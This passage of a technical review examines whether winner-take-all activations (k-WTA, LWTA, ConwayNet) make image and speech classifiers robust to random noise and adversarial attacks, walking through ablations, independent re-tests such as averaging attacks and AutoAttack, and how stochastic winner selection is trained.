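The one-layer result also does not quite fit the matching theory, which calls for a small share of active units in a large layer. The network with the biggest gain keeps 50 of only 150 units active in its dense layer. Its convolutional layer, with about 400 winners out of 4,320, fits the theory better and may account for most of the gain.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes or swaps one component of a network to see how much it contributed. Ahmad and Scheinkman tried four variants of the two-layer network.

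A variant with ordinary convolutional layers and a sparse third layer reached 91.2%, which is 3 points above the fully dense network and about half of the full gain. Its convolutional layers have 30 filters each, the same number as in the dense network, so extra filters can't explain the improvement. But the third layer's weights, outputs and width all changed together, so this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

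The other three variants keep the sparse convolutional layers and change the third layer. Together with the full sparse network, they cover every combination of sparse or dense weights with sparse or dense outputs.

| Third layer's outputs | 30% of weights non-zero | All weights non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners, 700 units | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| ReLU, 1,000 units | 64.2% | 93.0% |

The network that scored 93.0% combines sparse convolutional layers with an ordinary third layer, and it scored 4.8 points higher than the dense network. Most of the gain therefore comes from the convolutional layers. It is impossible to tell whether that part of the gain comes from the winner selection in those layers or from the additional filters.

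The top row is the cleanest comparison in the digit experiments because its two networks have the same widths and the same activation. Sparse weights improved the result there by 3.1 points. In the right-hand column, where the weights are dense, k-winners outputs did slightly worse than ReLU outputs, although the ReLU layer was also wider. So selecting winners in the third layer helped only when the weights were sparse too. Xiao and colleagues use k-WTA with dense weights throughout.

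The strangest result is the noise score of the 64.2% network, which is the lowest of all eight networks, below even that of the dense network with a single convolutional layer. This network differs from the 93.0% one only in its third-layer weights, and it still got 98.9% of the clean digits right. Ahmad and Scheinkman note this exception but don't explain it, and they still see a benefit from sparsity "at any level". They also give the share of non-zero weights in this network as 0.3% in the text but 30% in their list of network settings. If the smaller figure is correct, each unit would receive only about three values, which would make the low noise score much less surprising, but 0.3% may be a slip for the fraction 0.3.

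None of the variants removes boosting. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, sometimes made the dense networks slightly more robust, but it consistently lowered the accuracy of the sparse ones. Even with the best dropout setting, the dense networks had a much lower noise score than the sparse ones.

### Spoken words in noise

For speech, Ahmad and Scheinkman used the Google Speech Commands dataset, which holds 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 words. They kept the ten words from "zero" to "nine" and turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image of the loudness of 32 frequency bands over time. To test robustness, they blended the recordings with white noise at eleven levels from 0 to 50%.

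| Network | Noise score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8,730 | 471 |
| Dense, 50% dropout | 7,681 | 368 |
| Sparse | 11,233 | 1,013 |
| Super-sparse | 10,752 | 942 |

The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the dense one. Ahmad and Scheinkman don't give the number of test recordings, so the scores can't be turned into accuracy percentages. On clean speech, the sparse network and the dense one without dropout were about equally accurate.

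The speech test is better evidence for sparsity than the digit test because its dense and sparse networks have the same widths (64 filters, 64 filters and 1,000 units). The gap of 2,503 is also much larger than the variation between training runs. But the weights, activation and boosting all changed together, and without ablations on speech there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

The super-sparse network is a small test of the matching theory. Its dense layer has 1,500 units with 6.7% active, compared with 1,000 units and 10% active in the sparse network, so false matches should be rarer. The super-sparse network also has far fewer non-zero weights, which complicates the comparison. It scored lower than the sparse network, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

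*LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) reported smaller gains on speech from a milder form of competition. Active units inhibit each other more strongly the more similar their patterns are, and the layer settles on a code that describes the input with few active units. Unlike k-WTA, the layer doesn't fix the number of winners, and a unit's activity rises gradually from zero when it enters the code, as in the sparse encoder that Sulam and colleagues analysed.

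Dibbo and colleagues tested how well networks could tell apart three spoken words, "yes", "no" and "stop". They added background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, meaning that the speech had about 32 times the power of the noise. The noise reduced the accuracy of a plain network with two convolutional layers from 92.0% to 69.2%, and that of a version with competition in both layers from 96.2% to 76.8%. The advantage from competition therefore grew from 4.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Competition made almost no difference in ResNet18, a larger network with 18 layers, which scored 85.3% under noise with competition and 84.7% without it. Dibbo and colleagues suggest that the larger network was already more robust.

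Adding Gaussian noise to the features computed from the sound, rather than to the sound itself, reversed the result. At the highest noise level, the competing network's accuracy fell 5 points, from 95.0% to 90.0%, while the plain network's fell only 1 point, from 86.6% to 85.6%. The competing network was more accurate at every noise level, but it started 8.4 points ahead, so its higher accuracy under noise doesn't necessarily show that it resists noise better. Dibbo and colleagues say that short training on few samples may explain the head start.

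### From digits to photographs

Gains in robustness on digits are often smaller on harder images. *Suppressing the Unusual* (2016) tested a different family of activation functions on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and the gain was smaller on the photographs. The suggested reason is that CIFAR-10 has too few training images for a near-perfect classifier, which leaves many images so close to a decision boundary that a small disturbance pushes them across it.

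Nobody seems to have published a Gaussian-noise test of whole-layer k-WTA, or of LWTA, on CIFAR-10 or anything larger. Xiao and colleagues and Panousis and colleagues both trained such networks on CIFAR-10, but to study attacks. The test would take little compute, since it only requires running a trained network on noisy copies of the test images. *LayerAct* (2023) reports this kind of test for an unrelated activation function. That function was significantly better than ReLU at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 but not at 0.05, so the result can depend on the noise level.

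Ahmad and Scheinkman also report no comparison with ordinary networks trained on noisy inputs. Adding noise to the training images is the obvious remedy if one expects noise later, and it requires no change to the network. They varied the loudness, speed and pitch of their training recordings, but they don't mention adding noise. Their results show that sparse networks are more robust than ordinary ones to a disturbance that was absent from the training of both. It remains open whether sparsity would still help after training with noise, or could replace such training.

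### Hebbian training with divisive normalisation

The closest thing to a test of k-WTA on noisy photographs is probably an ablation by Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*. They rebuilt the first six blocks of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for CIFAR-10.

In each rebuilt block, a convolution and a ReLU come first. Divisive normalisation follows, which divides each response by a measure of how active the layer is. If y_k is the response of filter k at some position, M is the mean response of all filters at that position, and M_max is the largest such mean anywhere in the image, the new value is

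z_k = y_k / (σ·M_max + (1 − σ)·M), with σ = 0.1.

Dividing by M makes the filters compete, because a strong response from one filter raises the denominator for all the others at that position. The M_max term reduces how much this division amplifies weak responses in empty regions, where they are probably noise. For example, if M_max is 1 and a filter responds with 0.1 at a position where M is also 0.1, dividing by M alone would raise the response to 1, whereas the full formula gives 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

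Cekic and colleagues then apply a threshold, which they set separately for each filter and each image so that it keeps 20% of the values. In effect, this selects winners within each feature map, as Li and colleagues also do.

Training adds a second objective that rewards, at each position, a high average activation among the top 10% of filters and, with a smaller weight, a low average among the rest. This should widen the gap between the two groups. Cekic and colleagues call the method Hebbian and anti-Hebbian training, after the idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between cells that are active together.

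Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rebuilt network classified 64.0% of the test images correctly and the standard one 26.6%. But the rebuilt network was less accurate on clean images, at 87.3% against 92.5%. Neither network was trained on noisy images.

| Network | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 26.6% |
| All changes | 64.0% |
| Without the Hebbian objective | 50.4% |
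| Batch normalisation instead of divisive normalisation | 46.7% |
| Without the threshold | 37.5% |

Removing the threshold caused the largest loss, 26.5 points, which is encouraging for winner selection, at least within feature maps. But the three losses add up to 57.4 points, while the total gain is only 37.4, so the components evidently depend on each other. Cekic and colleagues didn't add the threshold alone to a standard network, which would have shown what selection can do by itself. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

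They also measured how noise travels through the network, dividing the size of each block's clean input by the size of the change that noise causes in it. This ratio is the inverse of the relative change calculated earlier for a wide layer with random weights, where k-WTA did worse than ReLU. In the trained network, the ratio is higher for the rebuilt blocks, especially the first six. Training can apparently overcome the problem that the random-weight model predicts, although the normalisation and the different grouping of competitors may account for much of the improvement.

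### ConwayNet and the value of simple smoothing

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, borrow their rule from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They call it lateral inhibition, though it can also excite. For each unit, the rule takes m, the mean of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then evaluates two fixed curves, Birth(m), which peaks near 5/8, and Survival(m), which peaks near 3/8. If the unit's own rescaled activation is z, the basic version outputs

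(1 − z)·Birth(m) + z·Survival(m).

A unit takes the Birth value if it is off and the Survival value if it is on. With the paper's settings, a unit at z = 0.9 outputs about 0.47 if its neighbours average 3/8, but only 0.008 if they are all zero. The rule therefore nearly erases an isolated bright speck.

This rule doesn't rank the units or fix how many stay active. The formula is smooth, so it avoids the jumps that occur in k-WTA when two units swap. Its parameters are set in advance and don't change during training.

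Cohen and Gilmore trained several kinds of network with and without the rule and tested them under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at a sensor. It grows with brightness, so a black pixel stays black. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three noise types at five standard strengths.

| Network | Data | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
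|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | MNIST | +14.7 | 13.9 to 15.5 |
| Two-layer convolutional | EMNIST (letters and digits) | +32.8 | 31.4 to 34.2 |
| Two-layer graph network | MNIST | +17.2 | 14.7 to 19.6 |
| 40-layer wide residual | CIFAR-10 | +6.3 | 4.4 to 8.3 |
| Two-layer fully connected | MNIST | +5.2 | 4.4 to 6.1 |
| Two-layer fully connected | EMNIST | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.0 |

The convolutional and graph networks gained the most from the winner-take-all rule. In both, the first layer with the rule takes the image as its input. In the wide residual network, which is much deeper, the layers with the rule receive only learned features. The graph network, which treats each pixel as a node linked to its neighbours, gained accuracy on average but lost it under shot noise. On CIFAR-10-C, a public set of corrupted photographs with milder noise, the rule raised the wide residual network's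 accuracy from 68.8% to 74.8% under Gaussian noise and from 76.3% to 79.2% under impulse noise.

The shot-noise results suggest that the rule helps with noise in the background. On MNIST-C, a similar public set of corrupted digits, the convolutional network scored 83.5% under impulse noise with the rule and 41.7% without it, but 85.0% under shot noise in both cases. Impulse noise scatters bright specks over the black background, whereas shot noise leaves the background clean.

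Cohen and Gilmore also applied noise to chosen parts of the digit images. When they replaced the digit's pixels with random values, the convolutional network with the rule did worse than the plain one, 60.5% against 74.4%. When they replaced the same number of background pixels, it did much better, 96.3% against 67.0%. So the rule makes this network better at ignoring clutter around the digit but more fragile when the strokes are damaged. Ahmad and Scheinkman didn't test the two regions separately, but the bright specks in their test also land mostly on black background, so part of their gain could come from ignoring background noise.

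In a further test, Cohen and Gilmore pasted a bright square at a random place in each digit image. Squares of up to 6 by 6 pixels changed fewer than 7% of the correct answers in either network. At 8 by 8, the share was 9.4% with the rule and 13.6% without it. At 10 by 10, which covers 13% of the image, the shares were 17.0% and 21.3%. They also used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's output to individual pixels. It attributed 28.8% of the output to the largest square with the rule and 49.0% without it. The rule thus reduced the square's influence much more than it reduced the number of errors.

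Little of the robustness to noise requires a Game-of-Life rule. Cohen and Gilmore replaced the rule in the convolutional network with a plain blur, which mixes each unit's output with the average of the neighbouring inputs.

| Convolutional network on MNIST | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|
| Plain | 76.4% |
| Game-of-Life rule | 91.7% |
| Blur with 90% weight on the neighbours | 87.2% |
| Blur with 95% weight on the neighbours | 90.9% |

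The stronger blur recovers nearly the whole gain, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower than the rule's. This is expected, since averaging eight independent noise values cuts their standard deviation by a factor of √8, about 2.8. A study that attributes noise resistance to competition should therefore include a smoothing control like this one, which Ahmad and Scheinkman's study lacks.

The fully connected results also depend on when training stops. In one series of runs, noise lowered the plain network's accuracy on MNIST by about 13 points early in training but by 4.5 at the end. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, noise lowered the accuracy of the network with the rule by 2.1 points early in training and 6.2 at the end. On three of the four datasets, the network with the rule was ahead early in training, but the plain network was ahead by the end. The table's gains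 for fully connected networks come from networks trained to the same clean accuracy, a point at which the plain network has not yet become robust.

Cohen and Gilmore acknowledge most of these limits. They chose the rule and several other settings while working on the same datasets and held none back for a final test. Cohen also has a patent pending on the method. They didn't train a plain network on noisy images. They did train their wide residual network on randomly distorted images, but chose distortions that add no pixel noise.

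## Tests with deliberate attacks: the first results and the independent re-tests

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues found that k-WTA networks resisted white-box attacks better than ReLU networks did, on every dataset and with every training method they tried. A year later, an independent group attacked the same kind of network and made it misclassify almost every image. The results differ because the two groups used different methods to search for images that fool the network.

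### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the input to increase the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low score.

1. Start from the test image plus a random change that stays within the budget ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. Its sign at each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
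3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Each update is x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α·sign(∇L(x_i, y))), where y is the true label and Proj is the clipping in step 4. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker uses it to increase the loss.

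With ε = 0.031, the attack can move a pixel value of 0.500 to anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531. If the random start puts it at 0.510 and the gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.531 after seven steps of α = 0.003 and remains there. If the sign flips at every step, the value moves back and forth between 0.510 and 0.513, however long the attack runs. Xiao and colleagues designed k-WTA to cause this second outcome, since the dense jumps described earlier make the gradient at one point a poor guide to the gradient at the next.

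Adversarial training runs this kind of attack during training and teaches the network to label the attacked images correctly. Xiao and colleagues used eight PGD steps for the attack.

### The first results

The tested networks were standard ones with every ReLU replaced by k-WTA and nothing else changed. The main tests used ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ε = 0.047.

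Each network was tested with four white-box attacks. PGD ran for 40 steps of 0.003. The momentum iterative method (MIM), which is similar to PGD but keeps part of its previous direction at each step, ran for 20 steps. The other two, C&W and DeepFool, search for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. The table gives accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most, for networks with γ = 0.1. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

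| Training | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, k-WTA | SVHN, ReLU | SVHN, k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 55.0% | 47.4% | 58.3% |

Other architectures showed similar gains. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, k-WTA raised robust accuracy from 46.3% to 52.4% in DenseNet-121 and from 43.1% to 50.4% in a wide residual network. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, a k-WTA network with ordinary training got 62.2% right, while the ReLU network got none.

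On the adversarially trained ReLU network for CIFAR-10, the four attacks left between 43.6% and 46.8% of the images correctly classified. On the k-WTA network, the range was much wider, from 50.7% to 70.4%. This suggests that some of the attacks failed for reasons other than the network's robustness. If so, even the strongest attack may have missed images that the network could be made to misclassify.

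Xiao and colleagues also varied γ in three architectures, starting at 0.2 and fine-tuning each network as they lowered γ. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose until γ reached about 0.1. Below that, both robust and clean accuracy fell steeply. Xiao and colleagues give ε as 0.31 for this experiment, ten times the value in the main tests, which is probably a slip for 0.031.

Their explanation is the trade-off described earlier between larger jumps and sparser ones. This may be right, but clean accuracy collapsed in the same range, so the sweep can't rule out that the sparsest networks had too few active units to classify well.

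For the comparison with LWTA, both activations kept the same share of units. At γ = 0.1, LWTA keeps one unit in each group of ten.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| LWTA, γ = 0.1 | 3.7% | 46.6% |
| k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 13.1% | 50.7% |

k-WTA came out ahead of LWTA in the other two architectures as well. All these LWTA figures come from the same four attacks, so they share whatever weaknesses those attacks have. They also concern LWTA with a fixed winner, and networks that draw the winner at random need separate tests.

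### Transfer attacks

An attacker without access to the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target. Xiao and colleagues did this with PGD on VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network. With ordinary training, the ReLU target correctly classified 18.9% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images and the k-WTA target 62.6%. With adversarial training, the gap shrank to 2.4 percentage points, with 71.0% for ReLU and 73.4% for k-WTA.

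They then trained two copies of each network from different random starting weights and used one copy to generate attacks on the other. With ordinary training, the attacked ReLU copy got only 4.8% of the images right, while the attacked k-WTA copy got 71.2%. Yet a direct PGD attack fools an ordinarily trained k-WTA network on most images. The perturbations apparently exploited jumps specific to one copy's weights, and the other copy had its jumps elsewhere.

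In arguing for k-WTA, Xiao and colleagues used transfer attacks to check for hidden gradients. Networks with hidden gradients can be easier to fool with black-box attacks than with gradient-based ones, but even the strongest transfer attack did less damage to the k-WTA networks than the white-box attacks did. However, they tried no other kind of black-box attack.

### Gaps in the first evaluation

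In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-examined thirteen published defences and bypassed all of them. They picked k-WTA because its designers invalidated the gradient on purpose. Researchers had previously called this kind of gradient masking a fundamental flaw, so a successful defence would have contradicted the accepted view.

The main objection to the first tests was that nobody had attacked k-WTA using only its outputs. A score-based attack sends the network slightly different images and compares the scores that come back, while a decision-based attack uses only the final labels. Both should be tested because gradient-based attacks aren't always stronger. For example, rounding an undefended network's output scores to a very fine grid makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere, so a gradient-based attack such as PGD has no direction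 to follow. The network is no safer than before, because an attacker can still see which way the scores move by comparing two images that are far enough apart.

Transfer attacks can't fill this gap. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and a perturbation that fools one often has to be much larger to fool the other. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They therefore usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%, and the claim for the adversarially trained k-WTA network was 50.7%.

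They also found smaller problems with the first tests. Xiao and colleagues ran the attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, which may have been too few to converge, and didn't repeat them from new random starts, which can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. C&W and DeepFool limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel value, so they should have left much higher accuracies than attacks built for the stated budget, but the accuracies were often only a few points apart.

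A plot of accuracy against ε, which can reveal a failing attack, was also missing. A large enough ε lets an attacker turn any image into one from another class, so if accuracy never reaches zero, the attack is failing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned this check into an automatic test that removes the limit on the perturbation and raises a warning if the attack still can't fool the network. The paper describes badly run evaluations as a widespread problem. The original tests of two other defences, for example, had used only 7 and 10 PGD steps.

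### Averaging over noisy copies

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the k-WTA networks that Xiao and colleagues released, with γ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss rose and fell, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance.

They then moved a photograph a tiny distance in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and tracked how far the true label's score was ahead of the runner-up's. The lead stayed roughly constant for a while, then jumped to a new level, and did this repeatedly. The gradient applies only to the plateau where it was computed, and a PGD step crosses many plateaus, so the step's direction is close to arbitrary.

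To get around this, they looked at the average behaviour of the loss over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, added each one to the image and combined the results into one direction. This took about two million noisy copies of every image attacked.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the loss has a consistent upward slope of 1 at some pixel value, but the jumps add a random error with a standard deviation of 50 to the slope measured from any one copy. A single copy then gives the right sign only 50.8% of the time. Averaging 20,000 independent copies divides the standard deviation by √20,000, or about 141, which reduces it to 0.35. The sign is then right 99.8% of the time. Averaging can't recover the exact gradient at one point, but the exact gradient is of little use in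 PGD.

An attacker can compute this average in two ways, which aren't equivalent when the loss has jumps. One is to average the gradients at the noisy copies. The other is to compare the loss at opposite points, x + δ and x − δ, and weight each direction δ by the difference. If the loss is flat between jumps, the average gradient is zero, but the attacker can still tell from the loss differences which way the loss increases. Tramèr and colleagues print a formula that averages gradients, but their discussion describes a black-box attack that estimates the direction from finite differences. With either method, the attacker needs to sample an area wide enough to contain many jumps.

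The attack reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from about 50% to 0.16%.

Xiao and colleagues had already noted that averaging defeats defences that add randomness to the network or its input. They expected k-WTA to be different because they knew of no smooth function that could approximate it during an attack, and they argued that the errors of any such approximation would accumulate from layer to layer. But the averaging attack doesn't need an approximation, because it runs the real network on every noisy copy of the input.

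Pintor and colleagues treat unstable gradients as a general type of attack failure and recommend the same remedy. They also propose a quick test for it. The evaluator measures the loss L₀ at an image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close by, and computes the average relative change,

V = min( (1/100)·Σ |(L₀ − L_i)/L₀|, 1 ).

If V is 10% or more, a plain gradient attack is unlikely to be reliable. k-WTA at γ = 0.1 would probably reach that threshold. The test takes 101 runs of the network per image, far fewer than the full averaging attack.

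Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the designers of all thirteen defences before publication. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't answer the first message. Tramèr and colleagues don't name that group, so we can't be certain that Xiao and colleagues accepted the result, though they probably did.

### Why adversarial training failed with k-WTA

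The fall to 0.16% is more surprising than the fall to 0%, because k-WTA was supposed to improve on adversarial training. The combination did far worse than adversarial training with ReLU, which had 43.6% robust accuracy in the first tests.

Adversarial training teaches a network to handle the images that the training attack produces, so if the attack can't reliably find damaging images, the network gets little practice on them. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other defences. The k-WTA network was trained against PGD with eight steps, on a loss surface where even 400 steps found errors only by chance. It probably learned to resist weak, nearly random perturbations, and its score against equally weak attacks at test time then looked like an improvement.

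The jumps may also directly reduce robustness, because a photograph that an ordinary network classifies correctly and confidently might be close to a plateau where a k-WTA network gives a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

Training a k-WTA network on images from the averaging attack and then attacking it again could separate the two explanations. If poor training images were the cause, robust accuracy should recover to around the level of a ReLU network. Using 20,000 copies per step would take a lot of computation, although a cruder average might be enough for training.

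### A later re-test with standard attacks

The averaging attack was built with k-WTA in mind, so its success doesn't show whether an attacker without that knowledge would also succeed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

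One of the networks in that study was a k-WTA model for CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a previously reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.031.

| Attack | What it uses | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, which seeks the smallest successful change | Gradients | 79.28% |
| Automatic PGD, usual loss | Gradients | 39.99% |
| Automatic PGD, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Gradients | 32.34% |
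| Square Attack, a random search | Scores only | 20.44% |
| All four together | | 18.50% |

FAB caused no additional errors. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused more errors than any of the other attacks with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. This is the symptom of gradient masking that Xiao and colleagues had looked for in their transfer tests. The study tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks under a limit on how much each pixel value could change, and the k-WTA network was the only one for which Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks.

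AutoAttack left 18.50% of the images correctly classified, compared with 0.16% after the averaging attack. The two tests may not have used exactly the same trained network, but the averaging attack also used hundreds of times as many evaluations per image, so the 18.50% is best read as the accuracy after a routine check.

Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, a standard adversarially trained network kept 44.04% accuracy, and the best of the 28 networks kept 59.53%. These 2020 figures are not the current record, but they show how far k-WTA fell short of its contemporaries.

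### Attacks that learn from the network's answers

The averaging attack and the four attacks in AutoAttack need either the network's weights or its output scores. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked whether k-WTA and eight other defences would at least protect a network when attackers cannot see its weights and receive only labels from it.

The attacker has some or all of the original training images and sends them to the defended network. It discards the original labels and uses the ones the network returns to train a substitute, a small network with four convolutional layers and two dense layers of 256 units. Over four rounds, the attacker adds slightly shifted copies of the images, gets labels for them from the defended network and retrains the substitute. It then runs six white-box attacks on the substitute, including PGD and MIM, and tests the resulting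 images on the defended network.

Mahmood and colleagues ran this attack with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images. As a baseline, they also tried a "pure" attacker that has all the images and their original labels but can't query the target. The undefended network was a 56-layer residual network with ReLU, and the k-WTA version had the same architecture. The researchers didn't use adversarial training on either network because they wanted to measure what each defence adds by itself.

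The following figures are for CIFAR-10 under MIM, the most effective of the six attacks on the undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues report the k-WTA results as differences from the undefended network, so the last column adds each difference to the undefended network's result.

| Attacker's training images | Undefended | Difference with k-WTA (points) | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | −1.8 | 77.5% |
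| 25% | 59.7% | −25.8 | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | −24.1 | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | −24.3 | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | −12.4 | 13.5% |
| 100%, no queries | 38.4% | +0.1 | 38.5% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the robust accuracies above. Under some weak attacks the undefended network scores almost 99%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 92.8%, so the attacks were probably tested only on images it already classified correctly.

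Mahmood and colleagues conclude that k-WTA performs about the same as no defence or slightly worse. They attribute the slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to the k-WTA network's lower clean accuracy, which they trace to differences between the two software libraries they used. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the results, because that gap was 5.3 points, while k-WTA lost about 24 to 26 points in three of the six rows.

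The k-WTA network did no worse than the undefended network when the attacker couldn't query it, but queries did it more damage. For an attacker with all the training images, they lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 12.5 points and the k-WTA network's by 25. One possible reason is that a small ReLU substitute learns the broad behaviour of the k-WTA network without its jumps. The substitute's gradients would then resemble the averaged ones that Tramèr and colleagues had to obtain with a great deal of computation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

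The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, were less dramatic. When the attacker had all the training images and could make queries, MIM reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11.1% and the k-WTA network's to 6.3%. Without queries, the accuracies were 35.1% and 36.3%.

The no-query results also cast doubt on the large advantage in Xiao and colleagues' transfer test, where k-WTA raised accuracy from 18.9% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found gains of 0.1 percentage points under MIM, 2.8 under PGD and 7.0 under a single-step attack. The two studies used different networks and substitute models, so this isn't an exact replication, but the earlier advantage evidently depends on the setup.

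### Gradient masking and random noise

The results of these re-tests closely fit the definition of gradient masking. For nearly every test image, there are images within the stated budget that fool a k-WTA network, and the activation only makes them harder to find by following the gradient. An attacker can get around this with averaging, random search or a substitute network.

The failure is very weak evidence of how a network handles random noise. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a total length of about 1.74. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a linear classifier whose nearest error lies within that distance could make frequent errors or practically none under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The attacks succeed in both cases, so a network with a robust accuracy of 0% may handle noise very well or less well.

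The plot of plateaus and jumps is a little more relevant to input noise, because Tramèr and colleagues made it by moving an image in a random direction. It shows that tiny random changes can abruptly shift a k-WTA network's scores. They plotted the true label's lead over the others as an illustration and didn't count how often random changes flip the label, as a noise test would.

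## Choosing the winner at random: stochastic local competition under attack

A k-WTA network gives the same answer every time it runs on the same image. A stochastic LWTA network chooses the winner in each group of units by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same image can pass through different units. Panousis and colleagues argue that this randomness keeps an attacker from finding a perturbation that works. Their best CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of about 80%, against 66% for the best competing method in their comparison. No outside group appears to have re-tested these networks.

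### From response strengths to a random winner

A stochastic LWTA layer consists of blocks of U units each. Every unit is linear, so its response h is just a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. A softmax function turns the responses in a block into winning probabilities:

P(unit u wins) = exp(h_u) / Σ_v exp(h_v).

The network then draws one winner per block, passes on its response unchanged and sets the others to zero.

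In a block of two units with responses 3.0 and 2.1, the exponentials of the responses are 20.1 and 8.2, so the first unit wins with probability 20.1/28.3, or 71%. The block outputs (3.0, 0) in 71% of runs and (0, 2.1) in the other 29%. Deterministic LWTA would output (3.0, 0) every time.

If the second response rises from 2.9 to 3.1, deterministic LWTA switches winners abruptly. In stochastic LWTA, the first unit's chance of winning falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. The output of a single run still jumps when the winner changes, but the average over many runs changes smoothly, so an attacker can follow it.

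The amount of randomness depends on the scale of the responses. With responses of 30 and 21 instead of 3.0 and 2.1, the first unit would win 99.99% of the time. A network can therefore learn to make some of these random choices nearly deterministic.

Panousis and colleagues tried two arrangements for convolutional layers. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity*, whole feature maps compete, and the softmax compares the sums of their responses over all positions. If one map of 32 by 32 positions leads another by an average of only 0.01 per position, its total lead is about 10, and it wins practically every time. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 follow-up by Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, draws a winner separately at every position. A lead of 0.01 at one position leaves the odds almost even, so this design is probably much more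 random.

### Training through a lottery

Gradient descent relies on measuring how a small change in the weights would change the loss. A randomly drawn winner doesn't provide this information, because a small change usually leaves the winner the same. During training, the network therefore replaces the draw with a continuous approximation called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

For each unit, it draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g = −log(−log V). It adds g to the logarithm of the unit's winning probability. Picking the unit with the largest total would reproduce the lottery exactly. The relaxation applies another softmax instead:

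weight of unit u = softmax((log P_u + g_u)/τ).

Here τ is a temperature, and lowering it moves the winner's weight closer to 1 and the others closer to 0. Suppose the draws for the example block are V = 0.3 and V = 0.8. The totals are −0.53 and 0.26, so the second unit wins. At τ = 0.67, a setting from the first paper, the weights are 0.24 and 0.76, and the block outputs (0.71, 1.60). At τ = 0.1, the second weight would be above 0.999. The weights vary smoothly with the responses, so the training error can be backpropagated through them. At test time, the network goes back to drawing an actual winner.

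The training objective is variational, meaning that it treats the winners as hidden random variables, and the network learns a probability distribution over them. The objective is the sum of the usual classification loss and a penalty for moving away from even odds. For a block of two units, the penalty is 0 when the odds are even, 0.09 at 71 to 29, and about 0.69 when one unit is certain to win. The odds in a block should therefore strongly favor one unit only where that helps to classify the training images.

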